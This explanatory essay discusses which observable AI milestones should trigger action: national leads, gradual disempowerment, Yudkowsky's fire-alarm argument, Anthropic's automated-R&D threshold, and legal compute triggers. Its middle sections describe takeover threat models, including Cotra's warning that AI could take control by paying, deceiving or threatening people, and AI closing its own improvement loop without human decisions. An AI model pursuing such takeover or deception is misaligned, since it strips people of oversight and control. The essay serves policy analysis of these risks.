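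Ding's cases are good evidence about economic strength over decades. They are weaker evidence about a lead that someone could use at once, because a government wouldn't have to retrain its workforce before attacking a rival's networks. An attacking country would have the same advantage over its rival that the attacker has over the hospital.

A lead of months would be decisive if the leader could use it to do something that its rivals couldn't undo after catching up. The leader could set off rapid self-improvement in its AI. If its research became ten times as fast while everyone else's stayed the same, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the old pace. It could also sabotage rivals' AI projects or disable their defences, although trying this against a nuclear power would be enormously risky.

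A short lead can also help defenders. The AI Security Institute treats the time before open models catch up as a chance to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools without safeguards. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor what people do with the copies. Four to seven months may be enough for a large software company to prepare, but it is unlikely to be enough for every hospital.

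### Losing influence without noticing

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the danger can no longer do much about it. This could come years before AI is in charge or economic growth visibly explodes, so people who watch for a dramatic takeover may be watching for the wrong event.

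He gives three examples. A laboratory might have a superhuman system safely contained but too little time to persuade its rivals not to release theirs. Fairly weak AI systems might earn so much money that nobody could win a political fight to restrict them, even as safety research fell further behind. Or AI-written propaganda might leave governments and the public too divided to take any risk from AI seriously. The last example requires only a system that is good at persuasion, so a point of no return could come before AGI.

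This idea is hard to use in practice, because nobody can observe whether later actions would have worked. Influence may also decline gradually over years, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, in which case the change would have no exact date but could still be important.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any jump in ability or any AI system that seeks power. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A shop sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, workers' pay has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up around 70%.

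If AI does the work more cheaply than people, less money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. The companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse these changes. Any firm or country that limits its use of AI risks losing to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

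Growth could hide the change, because people might become richer through investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities while the economy still appeared prosperous.

This kind of danger, unlike a cyberattack, depends on AI spreading through the whole economy. The delays that hold back the benefits would hold it back too, so people would have decades to respond if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption. People could also see the change happening, because statistical offices publish labour's share of income. That share might not fall far if some essential tasks still needed people. Noticing the decline would be easier than agreeing to stop it while each person was profiting from AI.

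Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like this one leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem, but little that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements or governments that change course. He compares people's reaction to AI with a bank run, in which customers who merely believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people believe AI is about to take their jobs or their freedom, their response could transform politics before AI can do either. He calls such a transformation a "social singularity".

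His historical examples illustrate the mechanism, but he doesn't claim they predict what will happen with AI. They are still a good reason to doubt that whole societies would give up their influence without resisting. They are also a reason to distinguish sudden social change from sudden progress in AI, since a false belief that AGI had arrived could cause a panic as easily as a true one. But resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. People might block AI in medicine, where it could help them, and fail to block it in the military, where governments fear falling behind.

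## What should people watch for and act on, if not the arrival of AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that no unmistakable moment will settle the argument about AGI, but they give opposite advice. Yudkowsky concluded in 2017 that people should start work on the dangers at once, because anyone who waits for agreement will act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a declaration of AGI calls for no action, and that businesses and governments should plan for the long term.

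### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. 75% of students who were alone responded to the smoke. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Only 10% of students responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, so they all appear calm to each other.

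A fire alarm solves this problem even though, in Yudkowsky's view, it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AI will produce evidence, like the smoke, but no shared signal like the alarm. After each advance, people can reasonably say that the task was easier than it had seemed. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, researchers mostly learned that a computer could play great chess without general intelligence.

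Experts may not see AGI coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky admits that many people who said an invention was fifty years away were right, but he argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same fifty years before an invention as it does two years before. He once asked a panel of AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, including a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

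In the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that people would never be able to treat AGI as imminent without fear of looking stupid or frightened, but much of that fear has gone. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't then agree on what to do, so he was right that no common signal for action would follow.

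One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, even a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI could work as an alarm, provided that governments and companies planned and practised their response beforehand.

### Time to correct mistakes

The two sides differ on whether people will still have time to act once the danger is plain. Yudkowsky thinks AI could quickly become so capable that nobody could correct a mistake. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quotes the closing lines of his essay, where he warned that people who wait for certainty will act too late to help much "in the best case". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to build over decades, which would leave time to respond to evidence as it arrives.

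Simple arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the extra damage if people wait for better evidence, and *C* the cost of acting now. Acting now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

A $1 billion precaution is worth taking now if the danger is more than 1% likely and waiting would add $100 billion to the damage. Waiting is sensible, even when the danger is probable, if later action would work nearly as well. But if later action would be useless, waiting risks the entire loss, and a small probability is enough to justify acting now.

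Narayanan and Kapoor also think that *C* is high for drastic measures. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They worry, for example, that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They also see little value in milder measures that only buy time. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that American export controls on chips would widen the lead over China by a few months at most, which matters little if the benefits take decades to spread. They advise businesses to test AI products carefully before relying on them.

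Both sides can still support measures that cost little and reduce uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organisation that plans to measure progress towards it. They also want people to work on bottlenecks instead of just pointing them out. If clinical trials delay AI-designed drugs, for instance, they would ask what stops researchers from doing more of the testing by computer simulation.

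### Toner's four milestones

A replacement for AGI has to pass the same two tests as the atomic bomb: people must be able to observe it, and it must call for a change of plan. Toner gives four examples of specific changes that people could name instead:

| Milestone | What people could observe | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Whether anyone still has to choose, run or check the experiments | How fast developers may proceed, and under whose supervision |
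| AI as adaptable as people | Whether it learns an unfamiliar job as fast as a new employee does | How to support people who can't find work |
| Self-sufficient AI | Whether its power stations, mines and chip factories can run without people | How much of that supply chain to automate |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | Nothing that researchers agree would settle it | How people may treat, copy or delete AI systems |

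Fully automated AI research is the strongest reason to change decisions now. Tom Davidson argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that it could make every other danger arrive closer together, leaving less time to deal with each. But outsiders would struggle to observe it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that the leading developers don't report systematically on how much of their research AI does, how much computing AI-directed experiments use, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's own ideas. Governments could ask for all three figures without defining AGI.

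Moral status fails the first test because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, so its own testimony is weak evidence. People would have to choose precautions that take little money or effort while still uncertain, since they are unlikely to observe anything that shows when to act.

Cotra developed the idea of self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. Her milestone is a population of AI systems, with all the machines they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to run robots that repair power lines, mine pure quartz, make chips from it and build new data centres. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

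This milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, even a very capable AI system might not keep running without them. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. Someone who expects them to take decades disagrees with her about what will happen rather than about the definition of a word.

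Mines and power stations are easier to see than a model's abilities, but Cotra expects an ambiguous period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether they could also replace the few remaining people. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by recording how long a chip factory or power station runs without human intervention.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because an AI system that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy itself. But she warns against waiting for it, because AI could take control by paying, deceiving or threatening people while it still depended on them for physical work. The milestone is more useful for working out what an AI system would do first if it were trying to become self-sufficient, and looking for signs of that.

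Toner also likes vivid markers, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Nobody would dispute that it had happened, but it would come far too late to prompt preparation.

### A threshold with a number

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangers and specify in advance how the company should respond. For example, OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research.

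Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. Doubling the researchers' productivity isn't enough. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change in pace, and the trend must seem likely to produce even more acceleration.

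Even with a threshold this exact, people disagreed about whether it had been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, reading her METR colleagues' wider investigation in November, thought it had been.

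On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall pace. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* notes that the decision does not mean AI can already improve itself without people.

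It is less clear that meeting the threshold changed what Anthropic did. The policy calls for the company to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and strengthen its security. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. But in October, before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

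Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either measure. Only Anthropic knew the original training date, and the 14-day rule exempts safety research, a category the company defines for itself.

Independent evaluators can help, but only to a limited extent. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) harder to check. But he argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing evidence about this threshold could help rivals cross it.

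### Does a person still decide?

Another possible trigger is a closed loop, in which AI systems plan, build and test their successors without a person making the important decisions. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In weak recursion, a technology helps produce more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and make its own successor, which he thinks has never happened.

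Ball sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of the strong kind. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people did much of the specifying. He supports laws that keep people in real control of AI development, along with outside evaluators, audits and disclosure of worrying incidents. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, which would also take away tools for making it safer.

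A closed loop would be a good reason to intervene, but people could close it gradually. A manager might approve every proposal from an AI system without understanding any of them. Inspectors would therefore have to check more than whether a person approved each plan. They might check how often people reject or change the system's plans and whether they can explain why. A trigger based on a closed loop would also miss some fast progress, because a laboratory could keep people in charge of every important decision and still improve its models at twice the old rate. Anthropic's threshold was meant to detect that danger.

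### What the law counts

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Ball wrote that there were no specific legal limits on what laboratories could do with self-improved systems. He didn't want detailed standards yet, because he doubted policymakers could design them well. Legislators have instead chosen triggers that are easier to measure.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also uses revenue. None of these laws uses AGI as a trigger.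 The closest term is the AI Act's "general-purpose AI model", a much broader category that already includes the models behind ordinary chatbots.

Developers can calculate training compute before they start, so this trigger can work before a dangerous model exists. But compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as software improves. Suppose a model needed 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2024, three times the European threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match that model in 2026 with a ninth as many operations, which is a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it would first have to find out that they were dangerous.

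A revenue threshold is easy to audit and spares small firms the paperwork. But it selects companies by whether they can afford to comply rather than by how dangerous their models are, so a start-up with a powerful model and no customers could escape the heaviest duties.

### Questions that forecasters can settle

Forecasters need a question that somebody can eventually answer, and its wording can change their forecasts by decades. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers that asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. For those asked about every *task* instead, the figure was 44 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers had no real model of the future. Readers on LessWrong pointed out a milder explanation. The researchers asked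 about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have led them to put the date for the last job further away.

Metaculus avoids some of this vagueness with detailed criteria. Its long-running question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT papers, so a much more capable model could fail because its developers trained it on most of the internet. Nobody has much commercial reason to run the whole set of tests. The criteria give the question a definite answer but make that answer less useful for deciding how to act.

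The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks whether most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. A poll can settle this question, and panellists can weigh evidence that nobody anticipated when it was written. But forecasters must predict other people's opinions as well as the technology, and the answer could depend on who sits on the panel. An alarm based on the poll would also have the fault Yudkowsky described, because it would go off only once most of the experts agreed.

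### Too early and too late

Suppose that in 2020 the United States had promised to pay every adult $1,000 a month once a machine passed Turing's test, to replace wages lost to AI. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, so payments to about 260 million adults would have begun that year, at a cost of $3.1 trillion a year. Unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026, so this trigger, though easy to observe, would have started the payments far too early.

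Anthropic's threshold may have the opposite fault. METR suspects that the company had crossed it by July 15, 118 days before Anthropic declared it met. At twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time. Some delay is hard to avoid when a company relies on test scores, because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time the model's scores reveal a faster trend.

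Anthropic's policy reduces this delay by letting the company act on what it expects. But forecasts can produce false alarms, so they are a better basis for easy, reversible steps, such as keeping better records of what AI agents do, than for a long halt to training. Outsiders also need to see a forecast to judge it. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.
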